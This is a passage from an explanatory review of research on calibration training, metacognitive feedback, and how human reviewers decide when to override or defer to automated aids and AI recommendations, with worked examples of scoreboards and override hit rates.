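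### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually grade stated probabilities with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (f − d)²

Here f is the stated probability of an event, and d is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. As Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, explain, two people can get the same score for quite different reasons, so researchers split it into three parts:

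Brier score = calibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration and discrimination are calculated from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and how often the event happened in that group, so lower is better. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the average squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall, so higher is better. Uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot affect, is b(1 − b), where b is the overall rate of the event.

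Suppose three doctors judge the same 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. Doctor E gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill. Doctor F gives 50 patients a 100% chance, and 40 of them are ill. F gives the other 50 a 0% chance, and 10 of them are ill. Doctor G sorts the patients into the same two groups as F but gives them chances of 80% and 20%.

| | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (lower is better) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
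| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

E's judgments are perfectly calibrated but useless, and E can improve only by learning to tell the patients apart. F could do as well as G without learning anything more about the patients, if she learned that she is right only 80% of the time when she feels certain.

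G discriminates between ill and healthy patients, but she is 80% sure of every diagnosis, so her confidence, like that of the screener who was 70% confident in every call, doesn't separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Stone and Opel make the same point about a doctor who predicts the sex of newborns. Discrimination between events depends mostly on knowledge of the subject, but a reviewer choosing what to override also needs to discriminate between her own right and wrong answers. Psychologists who study perception call this second ability *metacognitive sensitivity*. Experiments differ in which of the two abilities they measure.

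### Training in calibration

The best-known training experiments are in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). In the first, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, choosing between two answers and stating the probability that they were right. After each session, they received several scores and a graph of their confidence against their accuracy, which an experimenter discussed with them for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. According to Stone and Opel's review, discrimination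 did not improve.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested 15 of the 24 people they had trained between three months and a year earlier. They compared them with 12 untrained people and eight "experts", psychologists and research assistants familiar with the literature on overconfidence. Each person answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. The trained group's calibration score was 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for the untrained group (lower is better). Trained people claimed certainty on 9.6% of questions and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people claimed it on 22.4% and were right on 85%.

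So something had lasted, but it was not a better sense of which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half using the facts themselves, since two cities of similar size are harder to rank than two of very different size. They then calculated

sensitivity = (confidence on easy − confidence on hard) / (accuracy on easy − accuracy on hard)

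A person whose confidence fully tracked difficulty would score 1. The untrained group averaged 0.37 and the trained group 0.30, so the trained group did no better. If a trained person's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from hard questions to easy ones, her confidence would rise by only about six. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that the trained group was better calibrated in any general sense. Its members got about two-thirds of the questions right both at the end of training and in the new test, so they may have learned only a level of confidence that suited questions of that difficulty.

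The experts scored 0.60 on sensitivity, clearly better than the other groups. But all eight were underconfident, by an average of 6.8 percentage points, and their calibration score was no better than that of untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the experts had tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. A reviewer who has read that people override too often could easily overcorrect too, and override too rarely.

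Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, used forecasts of football games to test whether feedback about discrimination helps people learn to discriminate. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Those who saw their calibration became better calibrated, again in a single step. Those who saw their discrimination scores did little better than people who saw only the results of the games. A discrimination score measures how well someone separates likely events from unlikely ones, but it doesn't show her what to look for.

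More recent trials have mostly tested short courses. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and the Brier score. Better calibration improves the Brier score by itself, so the better score doesn't imply that the students had become better at telling winners from losers.

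Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course that takes three to four hours. The course gives people repeated tests with answers and scores, and teaches techniques such as assuming that their judgment is wrong and thinking of reasons why. In the researchers' own tests, the analysts judged 20 true/false statements about city populations, and for 20 other cities gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the population.

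Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges but underconfident about the true/false statements. Afterwards, they were better calibrated on the ranges but even more underconfident about the statements. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made people less confident without making them better at monitoring their own judgment. The study had no comparison group, so practice or a change of mood between the tests could have contributed. But a general improvement in self-knowledge should have raised the analysts' confidence about the statements, and it fell instead.

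### Teaching people about the subject

Stone and Opel compared feedback about the person with information about the task. Their participants were 84 students who knew little about art history. Each saw 100 slides of artworks and, for each one, stated the probability that the work came from the later of two given periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how another group of students had done on them.

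The students then split into three groups. In the performance feedback group, each student received a graph of her own calibration and discussed it for a few minutes with an experimenter, who mainly advised her to avoid extreme probabilities. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on what distinguishes the art of each period, took notes, and practised on 20 of the slides. The control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. These are the results for the hard slides, before and after.

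| | Own calibration | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Correct answers | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination but did not reduce overconfidence. Both groups improved their Brier scores, so an employer who looked only at that score would think the two methods had similar effects.

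The students who had seen their own calibration became less overconfident mostly by avoiding extreme answers. The other two groups used 0% and 100% more than any other response, while this group made most of its judgments between 30% and 70%. On the hard slides, its average confidence fell from about 75% to 69%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

The lecture taught people about art but also made them more overconfident. Their average confidence on the hard slides rose from about 75% to 90%, though they got 71% right. On the easy slides, their overconfidence rose from 4 to 11 percentage points. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer presented the rules as more reliable than they were, so the students reasonably assumed that they had learned a lot. The lecture's advantage in discrimination was clear only on the hard slides. On the easy ones, the control group improved nearly as much, and it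 isn't clear from the experiment why.

Two older studies also reported gains in discrimination. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1977, people who had studied samples of European and American handwriting identified 71% correctly, compared with 51% for people without the training. The trained group was tested on the same samples they had studied, so some of the gain may have been memory, but either way it came from learning about the material, as in the art lecture. A 1988 experiment by Sharp, Cutler and Penrod is harder to dismiss, because people who received feedback on their own performance improved in discrimination but not in calibration. Stone and Opel think that gain was an artefact. The analysis left out unanswered questions, more than a third of the total, and the feedback may have encouraged people to use a wider variety of probabilities, which can raise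 a discrimination score even when nobody has learned anything. Their explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Feedback after every judgment

Perhaps people don't learn to recognise their errors from summaries but would if they were told about each one immediately. Haddara and Rahnev (2022) ran the largest test of this idea, reported in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*. In two experiments, a total of 518 adults made simple visual judgments. About half were told after each trial whether they had been right, and the others were never told.

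Haddara and Rahnev found that feedback did not change how well people could tell the stimuli apart, even after seven days of training. Nor did it change their metacognitive sensitivity, so their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were wrong. But it did reduce their bias towards one of the possible answers and improve their calibration. The researchers concluded that people had used the feedback to adjust their strategy, and that it had not improved their underlying ability.

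Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2024) disagree, at least for some tasks, in *Improving metacognitive ability with practice*. Across six experiments, 46 participants judged visual patterns and reported high or low confidence. High confidence earned more than low confidence if the answer was right, but brought a penalty if it was wrong. Participants could therefore tell from the reward both whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been justified.

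The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates the noise in a person's sense of her own reliability. This noise fell by a median of 4.90 units in the main experiment, in which the patterns had six levels of contrast and people saw their reward after every trial. It fell by 1.19 units when people saw their rewards only after each block of 50 trials, and by a statistically insignificant 0.11 when they never saw them. Six levels of contrast give people more to learn about when their eyes are reliable, and learning seemed weaker with only two levels, though the difference was not significant.

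The two sets of findings may differ because of how the researchers measured the ability. A standard measure of metacognitive sensitivity showed no significant change in Boundy-Singer and colleagues' data either. They argue that it can't detect learning over a few hundred trials. In their simulations, its correlation with the true amount of learning was −0.01, compared with 0.77 for their own model. But a measure that is too noisy for a few hundred trials should do better over seven days, and Haddara and Rahnev still found no effect. Boundy-Singer and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train metacognition had also given inconsistent results. Haddara and Rahnev's negative result comes from far more participants. The positive result suggests that the most promising approach is to give immediate feedback on confidence itself, in a task where reliability varies a lot from case to case.

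### Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project

Laboratory tasks last hours or days, and few resemble a job. The Good Judgment Project came closer to real work. This university research team competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and the project graded their estimates with Brier scores once the outcomes were known. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training course and some to work in teams.

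Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that, in the first two years, training, teamwork, and putting the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams each improved both calibration and discrimination, even though the questions were hard. Over four years, training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training.

These results aren't evidence that seeing one's own scores improves discrimination. Untrained forecasters also received scores, so comparing them with trained forecasters tests the effect of the training. The course taught people how to think about the questions, for instance by starting from how often similar events had happened before and by averaging several estimates. This is closer to Stone and Opel's lecture than to their calibration graphs. Teams shared information about the questions, and the project chose people for the elite teams because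 they were already good forecasters. The course also combined so many methods that the researchers could not tell which ones worked. Kelly and Mandel summarise a later study in which training that included performance feedback improved calibration by reducing overconfidence.

### When feedback makes people worse

Feedback can also do harm. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 measurements of how feedback affected performance on many kinds of task. On average, feedback improved performance moderately, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but it lowered performance in more than a third of cases. They proposed that feedback works less well the more it draws attention to the person and away from the task. On this theory, ranking reviewers by hit rate is riskier than showing a reviewer a list of cases in which she missed something, because a ranking draws her attention to how she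 compares with her colleagues. Few of the tasks in the meta-analysis resembled overriding a model, so the theory is a reason to be cautious about rankings, but it doesn't establish that they would make reviewers perform worse.

A few results can push confidence in the wrong direction. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but weren't. Those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In a 1997 experiment with a vocabulary test, outcome feedback made people more overconfident, presumably because they overestimated how well they were doing. Stone and Opel suggest that outcome feedback corrects confidence only to the extent that it gives people an accurate impression of their overall performance. A reviewer whose first three overrides happen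 to fail will get an inaccurate impression.

### From confidence to overrides

A well-calibrated reviewer can still override too often if she forgets how good the model is. Suppose that the model is right on 85% of yes/no cases, that her confidence in her own answer is c, and that her errors are unrelated to the model's. When the two disagree, the chance that she is the one who is right is

0.15c / (0.15c + 0.85(1 − c))

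When a reviewer disagrees with a model that is 85% accurate, the chance that she is right is only 29% if she is 70% confident, and 61% if she is 90% confident. The chance reaches 50% when her confidence equals the model's accuracy, so if wrongly overriding the model is as harmful as wrongly deferring to it, she should override only when she is more than 85% sure.

Applying this rule to Stone and Opel's students suggests how each kind of feedback would affect overrides, though they never saw a model. The students who saw their own calibration made most of their judgments between 30% and 70%, so they were rarely more than 70% sure of either answer and would have accepted nearly all of the model's answers. That would have been sensible on the hard slides, where they were right only 58% of the time. The students who heard the lecture would have had more right answers to correct the model with.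 But their confidence averaged 90% and their accuracy 71%, so they would also have overruled the model on many slides where it was more likely to be right.

Calibration training can sometimes improve the choice of overrides. Suppose two reviewers each have the record from the 1,000-case example, in which 90 of 200 overrides were right. Reviewer H is 80% sure of every override. Reviewer I is 90% sure of 100 overrides, of which 70 are right, and 70% sure of the other 100, of which 20 are right. Both are overconfident by an average of 35 percentage points.

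If training teaches Reviewer H that she is right only 45% of the time when she feels 80% confident, she gives up all 200 overrides, and final accuracy rises from 83.0% to the model's 85.0%. Reviewer I learns that she is right 70% of the time when she feels 90% confident, but only 20% of the time when she feels 70% confident. She keeps the 100 overrides she made at 90% confidence and drops the rest. Accuracy rises to 89.0% and her hit rate to 70%, while her catch rate falls from 60% to 47%. After the same training, Reviewer H accepts every model answer, while Reviewer I becomes a much better reviewer because she could already tell her good overrides from her bad ones and had only set her threshold for overriding too low.

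Even for reviewer I, the benefit depends on how much she lowers her confidence. If she took off 35 percentage points every time, she would be 55% sure of her better overrides and would still make them. If she took off 45, she would be less than 50% sure of every override and would end up where H did. The experts in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study and the analysts in Kelly and Mandel's show that people trying to be less confident can easily go too far.

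Calibration training therefore relies on whatever discrimination a reviewer already has. It doesn't help her notice that a case she feels unsure about is one she would get right. The exceptions fit this account reasonably well. Discrimination improved when people learned about handwriting, art or forecasting methods, and possibly when each confidence judgment got an immediate reward or penalty. Apart from the disputed 1988 experiment, it didn't improve when people saw a summary of their own accuracy. An override record that contains only a hit rate is such a summary. A record that lists the cases, with the reason for each override and what happened afterwards, gives the reviewer something to learn from. But a screener in Allegheny County may wait months to find out whether she was right, while Boundy-Singer and colleagues' participants found out after every trial.

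## Experiments that show people their score beside the machine's

A reviewer who knows her own accuracy still has to compare it with the model's before she can decide when to override. A simple scoreboard showing her errors beside the model's would help her do this. Psychologists were testing versions of this by the late 1990s, using automated aids far cruder than today's models, and the early results were discouraging.

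### Betting against a better machine

Some Gulf War soldiers told interviewers that they had turned off their automated systems. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, tries to explain why people sometimes refuse such help and at other times rely on it too much.

In one set of experiments, students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. Roughly half the photographs contained a soldier in camouflage. For each photograph, students said whether a soldier was there and how confident they were before seeing the answer from a "contrast detector", which the researchers described as a program that scanned the picture for signs of a person. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made.

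Each student then chose whether to be paid for her own answers or the aid's. The researchers would pick ten slides at random and pay 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every right answer. Among students who had just learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. In a related study by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

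The students had little money at stake. A student who was right on 80% of slides and had an aid that was right on 90% could expect $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from the aid's, so choosing her own cost her 50 cents. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would make people refuse the aid less often, but these experiments didn't vary the stakes. Elsewhere in the same report they argue almost the reverse, that people with a lot to gain or lose will put in more effort and rely on themselves, and that under-reliance may be the bigger problem in combat. The experiments therefore don't show whether a doctor or a child-welfare screener would refuse a more accurate aid as often as the students did.

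Scores did have an effect in a later experiment with the same slides. Feedback showing that the aid had the better record reduced under-reliance, whether students saw it after each slide, at the end, or both. But the bet was all or nothing, so students couldn't keep the slides they were good at and hand over the rest. Because deferring was the right choice, the experiments test only whether scores can teach people to defer when they should.

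People's expectations of machines may have made this lesson harder to learn. Before starting, some students estimated how many errors their aid would make in 200 slides. Those expecting an automated aid predicted about 14 on average (93% accuracy), while those expecting a previous participant's answers predicted about 46 (77%). Yet Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, found in three experiments with nearly 275 students that people were more likely to under-use an automated aid than a human one. Their explanation is that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so its mistakes count heavily against it. An aid that makes 20 errors in 200 slides may therefore disappoint a student who would make twice as many.

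### When the aid answers first

When a companion experiment showed students the aid's verdict before they answered, the pattern reversed, and they were more likely to go wrong by following the aid than by ignoring it. The verdict was either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Students knew the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. Using signal detection theory, the researchers estimated the students' error rate at 0.27 on slides where the aid was wrong and 0.13 on slides where it was right.

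Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to *automation bias*, a term Mosier and Skitka coined in 1996 for using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of searching for information oneself. A student who glimpses a slide and then reads "absent" can answer without trying to recall what she saw, while a student who answers first has already made that effort and takes the aid's verdict as a comment on her decision. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output were similarly reluctant to change it.

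The comparison is loose because it sets slide-by-slide errors in one experiment against a single bet in others. Someone who ignored the aid would probably make errors at the same rate whether it was right or wrong, but anyone who uses a good aid sensibly will do worse when it is wrong. The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 is therefore evidence that the aid influenced the students, but not that it influenced them too much. A better sign of poor judgment is that they relied on the 90% accurate aid no more than on the 60% accurate one. They had learned the aid's accuracy only at the start, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that continual feedback might have made a difference.

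In most workplaces, reviewers see the model's recommendation before making their own judgment, as they did in the companion experiment. A scoreboard that encourages deference could do harm there, because the reviewers who need it may already be accepting too many recommendations.

### Misjudging the odds and disregarding them

Some of the students who bet on themselves apparently didn't accept what the scores implied. In one experiment, 23% explained that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Among students whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% correctly said that they would earn no more by switching. Others gave reasons unrelated to accuracy. One wrote that payment for her own performance seemed more "fair". About 17% of students with an automated aid cited a moral obligation of this kind, compared with 44% of those with a human aid.

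Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, separate two kinds of error. A person makes an *appraisal error* when she misjudges how well she or the machine would do. She makes an *action error*, which the researchers later called an intent error, when she knows which option is likely to do better and picks the other. They also describe a third mistake, failing to notice that there is a choice, but a reviewer who is shown a recommendation is unlikely to make it.

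Showing people the scores can correct the first error but not the second, because a person making the second error already knows what the scores are likely to show. In 2007 the same three researchers published an experiment that tried to address both. Among participants who received only feedback, 55% still refused the aid, compared with 29% of those who also received training with scenarios. Since both groups had the feedback, the difference of 26 percentage points must come from the training or from chance. Most likely, many of the 55% understood the scores and still preferred to rely on themselves, although the training may also have made the scores easier to believe.

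If a reviewer keeps overriding at a poor hit rate and doesn't know her record, her employer should show it to her. Another chart is unlikely to help if she already knows her record and overrides because she feels that the decision ought to be hers. Refusing the aid was always a mistake in the bet, so training that made people refuse less could only help them. But in a job where some overrides are worth keeping, the same training might remove those as well.

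### Feedback that invites exceptions

In an older experiment, feedback made people follow a rule less. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, asked people to judge from three grades on a report card whether a student had graduated with honours. They also gave participants a rule, which was to answer "honours" if there were two or more A's and "no honours" otherwise. The rule was right 70% of the time. One group read a warning that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it. Those who received feedback during the task departed from it more than those who received none.

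Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, suggest several reasons. Participants may have doubted the rule, thought they knew more about college grades than it captured, had too little training, or taken the warning as a challenge. None of these explains well why feedback made matters worse. A likely reason is that people who get feedback see the rule fail on nearly a third of the cards and are tempted to look for a pattern behind each failure, whereas people without feedback never see it fail.

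If there is no pattern to find, looking for one is expensive. Departures from a 70% rule will then be right only 30% of the time. Someone who departs on a quarter of the cards will be right on

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

of them, and she will remember some successes. A list of cases with their outcomes can therefore give a reviewer material for false theories. A running total for the rule and for her own departures would have helped to check them.

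People have resisted other decision aids too. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports three experiments in which people predicted from five facts whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. The experiments tested whether people neglected the equation partly because they were overconfident in their own intuition. Liang and colleagues cite the work as a sign that people can learn to rely on a better aid with enough experience and feedback, though this is not guaranteed.

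### A better aid and a worse one

When an aid is always better than the person using it, researchers can't tell whether people who follow it are using good judgment or just obeying. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) avoided this problem in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* by using one aid that was better than their participants and another that was worse.

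Eighty students at Tel Aviv University used the length of bars on a screen to judge whether a product was faulty. They first worked alone. Half then used an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half used one that was right 70% of the time. Everyone practised with feedback, but during the next 200 judgments only half of each group were told after each decision whether they had been right.

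Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory that describes how well someone tells faulty products from sound ones, regardless of any bias towards one answer. For someone without such a bias, d′ can be converted into a percentage of correct answers.

| | d′ | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| With the better aid, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
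| With the better aid and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| With the worse aid, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
| With the worse aid and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |

Feedback considerably improved the performance of students with the better aid. It made no difference to the performance of those with the worse one, who did slightly worse than they had alone. Feedback also made students follow their aid's advice more, with no clear sign that the increase depended on which aid they had, as one would expect if they were learning to defer. Students with the better aid also improved only to just below what the aid could achieve by itself, as Reviewer A did in the 1,000-case example.

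A weaker aid can still be worth consulting, because it may catch mistakes that the person makes. But these students gave its advice the wrong weight, and 200 rounds of feedback didn't correct this. The feedback showed only whether the final decision was right, so a student had to work out how good her aid was by remembering when its advice had differed from her own judgment.

Wiczorek and Meyer expected people to compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever was higher, but the results didn't fit. Feedback left trust unchanged and raised people's confidence in the decisions they made with the aid's help. Their earlier confidence in working alone didn't predict how much they followed its advice. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the arrangement as teamwork and feel they should take some of the aid's advice, however poor, and contribute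 something of their own, however good the aid. If so, many people aren't making the comparison that seeing both scores is meant to inform.

### Learning when to ask

Liang and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They gave psychology students in Sydney an aid that the students knew was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard items. Without help, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy items and about 52% of the time on hard ones, little better than guessing. The best plan was therefore to ignore the aid on easy items and follow it on hard ones.

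In the first pair of experiments, 55 students classified mammograms as cancerous or normal, and 32 judged whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right. They trained on easy items with feedback, then worked without feedback. The aid's advice appeared automatically on half the items in some blocks and on none in others. On easy items, the advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points for mammograms and three for dots, so students were evidently overruling it when it was wrong. On hard items, it raised accuracy by 13 points for mammograms and 4 for dots. Even so, both groups were right on only about 60% of the hard items where advice appeared, though always accepting it would have made them right on 70%.

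In this design, the aid could only signal "cancer" or "left", so students may have drawn conclusions when it gave no signal. It also gave advice to students who might not have wanted any. In the second experiment, 162 students judged moving dots and could press a key and wait one second to see the aid's answer. The aid could now indicate either direction. Half the students had trained on easy images only, and the rest on easy images and then hard ones. Within each group, half saw a summary after every block of 80 images, with their accuracy on easy and hard images separately and the number of times they had asked for help.

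All 65 students in the third experiment trained on both kinds of image. Their summaries now included the aid's score as well as their own, and their bonus depended on doing well on hard images. Half also received a hint that they could get 70% of the hard images right by using the aid on them. After each block, these students read how much better or worse they would have done by following the hint.

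The table separates the effects on how often students asked for the aid's answer.

| What some students had and others lacked | Requests with it | Requests without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hard images (requests on hard images) | 40% | 30% |
| Summaries, after training on both kinds (requests on all images) | 27% | 21% |
| Summaries, after training on easy images only (requests on all images) | 15% | 24% |
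| Strategy hint (requests on hard images) | 56% | 47% |

Training on hard images had a clear effect on requests for help, and the effect was well targeted, since requests on easy images stayed at 8%. It didn't make students any better at seeing the motion. Summaries had no overall effect, though they seem to have reduced requests among students who had never practised on hard images. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that these students used the summary to track their own improvement, and that asking for help would have deprived them of practice. The hint's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Students with the hint reached the 65% target on hard images in more blocks, 4.2 on average against 3.3, but Liang and colleagues are cautious about that result.

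The training also scored students, so we can't conclude that experience teaches and scores don't. Students learned after every image whether they had been right, and at the end they saw a summary showing that they had got 53% of the hard images right. They therefore already had most of the information in the later summaries. They lacked only the aid's actual score, and the instructions had already given its expected accuracy as 70%.

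The experiments also don't isolate the effect of showing the two scores side by side. Everyone in the third experiment saw both, so there was no comparison group. People made more requests on hard images than in the second experiment, even without the hint, but the bonus scheme had also changed.

The students became selective about when they asked for help. In the third experiment, their requests on hard images rose from block to block, while requests on easy ones stayed level. When they asked for help on a hard image, every group agreed with the aid at least 83% of the time on average. When they asked on an easy image and the aid was wrong, they often overruled it.

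| | Easy images | Hard images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Working alone | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| What students achieved | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Using the aid on hard images only | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The students beat both the aid and their own unaided performance, which nobody could do by always deferring to the aid. This is the clearest case so far of people relying on themselves at the right times after learning how accurate they are. But they achieved only about half of the available gain, and all of the shortfall was on the hard images, where they didn't ask for help 44% of the time even with the hint. Self-reliance was the right policy on easy images, so good choices there could have come from a simple preference for one's own judgment. Many students also relied on themselves on hard images, where it hurt their performance, much like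 those who had bet on themselves at Fort Sill.

### What made selectivity possible

The task made selectivity easier than it would be in most jobs, partly because students could see which images were hard. On easy images, 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, and on hard ones only 1% or 2% did, so a student could quickly tell when she didn't know the answer. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) similarly suggests that differences in difficulty may affect whether people use automation if those differences are noticeable enough. A screener in Allegheny County has no such signal, because a call that will turn out badly can sound like any other.

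The summaries also gave separate scores for the two kinds of image. Suppose that a student sees the aid's answer every time, always sticks to her own, and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. When they disagree on an easy image, she is right 89% of the time:

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.89

On a hard image, the same calculation with 52% in place of 95% gives 32%. With equal numbers of each, her overall hit rate would be 54%. If both kinds of error were equally serious, she would conclude from that figure that she should carry on as before, although her overrides on hard images were doing considerable harm. A scoreboard with a single hit rate would have hidden this problem, which these students most needed to know about.

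The gaps between person and aid were also large, at 25 points in the student's favour on easy images and 18 in the aid's favour on hard ones. By the same calculation as for hit rates, a student whose true accuracy on hard images is 52% needs about 54 of them, or less than a block and a half, to detect that it is below the aid's 70%. If her accuracy were 65%, she would need about 675. She would also have less to gain, since someone with 75% accuracy on easy images and 65% on hard ones would score 70% alone and only 72.5% with perfect use of the aid.

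Finally, the aid was equally accurate on easy and hard images, and its accuracy did not change during the experiment. Liang and colleagues argue that equal accuracy is realistic in some settings, since an algorithm may work quite differently from a person. They cite an image classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. In other settings, the machine will also do worse on the cases people find hard. An aid with the same 70% average might be right on 90% of easy images and 50% of hard ones. Asking it for help on the hard ones would then gain nothing. The scoreboard should therefore show both the person's and the machine's scores for each kind of case.

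An aid whose accuracy changes is harder to judge. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, a researcher's account of one such experiment, describes an aid that was right 50% of the time at the start and improved until it was always right. Users' trust fell throughout the 300 trials, even after the aid had become perfect. The researcher attributes this to people quickly deciding that the advice wasn't worth considering and no longer checking it. The lack of direct feedback on performance may also have contributed. In a second experiment, the aid was right 70% of the time at the start, and trust rose as it improved.

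Feedback might break this pattern by showing people improvements they have stopped looking for. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), a paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, examines this question for automation whose reliability changes. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) compared how well feedback on the machine and feedback on the person help people notice such changes. The study had two groups of ten participants, so only a large difference would have been easy to detect.

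A scoreboard that only adds up results can hide a change in accuracy. Suppose a model is right on half of its first 150 cases and 90% of the next 50. Its running total is 120 out of 200, or 60%. A reviewer who has been right 75% of the time will see a score well above the model's, even though the model now makes fewer than half as many errors as she does.

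## Experiments that correct reviewers' self-confidence before AI advice

A scoreboard gives a reviewer averages, but she decides one case at a time, and often her only guide to a particular case is how confident she feels. Many AI systems also display a confidence level for each recommendation, so a natural rule is to follow whichever judgment, hers or the AI's, has the higher confidence. Several research teams have tried to make this rule work better by correcting people's self-confidence before they see any advice.

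### How wrong confidence misplaces overrides

When a reviewer and an AI disagree about a yes/no case and their errors are unrelated, whichever is more accurate on similar cases is more likely to be right. So if both are well calibrated, and false positives and false negatives are equally serious, the best policy is to follow whichever is more confident. The table shows what happens when one of them is poorly calibrated. Its last column uses the same calculation as the earlier example of a model that is 85% accurate, but with the true accuracies.

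| | Her confidence (true accuracy) | AI's confidence (true accuracy) | What she does | Chance she was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is overconfident | 80% (60%) | 70% (70%) | Overrides | 39% |
| She is underconfident | 60% (80%) | 70% (70%) | Accepts | 63% |
| The AI is overconfident | 75% (75%) | 90% (60%) | Accepts | 67% |

Correcting her self-confidence would prevent the first two mistakes but not the third.

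People do seem to make this comparison, at least roughly. The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the gap between the AI's confidence and the person's influences whether people rely on its advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) similarly describes people weighing their confidence in the aid against their confidence in themselves when using reminders and study notes. But among Wiczorek and Meyer's students, confidence in working alone didn't predict how much they followed the aid. Correcting self-confidence is therefore likely to change some overrides but not all.

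### Feedback on confidence, case by case

Ma and colleagues ran three experiments in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. In the experiments with an AI, participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. They then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases, and its confidence was well calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten cases, of which it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right.

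The first experiment, with 94 people, did not adjust participants' self-confidence. Those whose self-confidence was less well calibrated overrode more of the AI's correct recommendations and accepted more of its wrong ones, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.34. About half the participants also saw the AI's confidence. This didn't make them more accurate or better calibrated, but they overrode the AI more often, so they caught more of its errors and overturned more of its correct answers.

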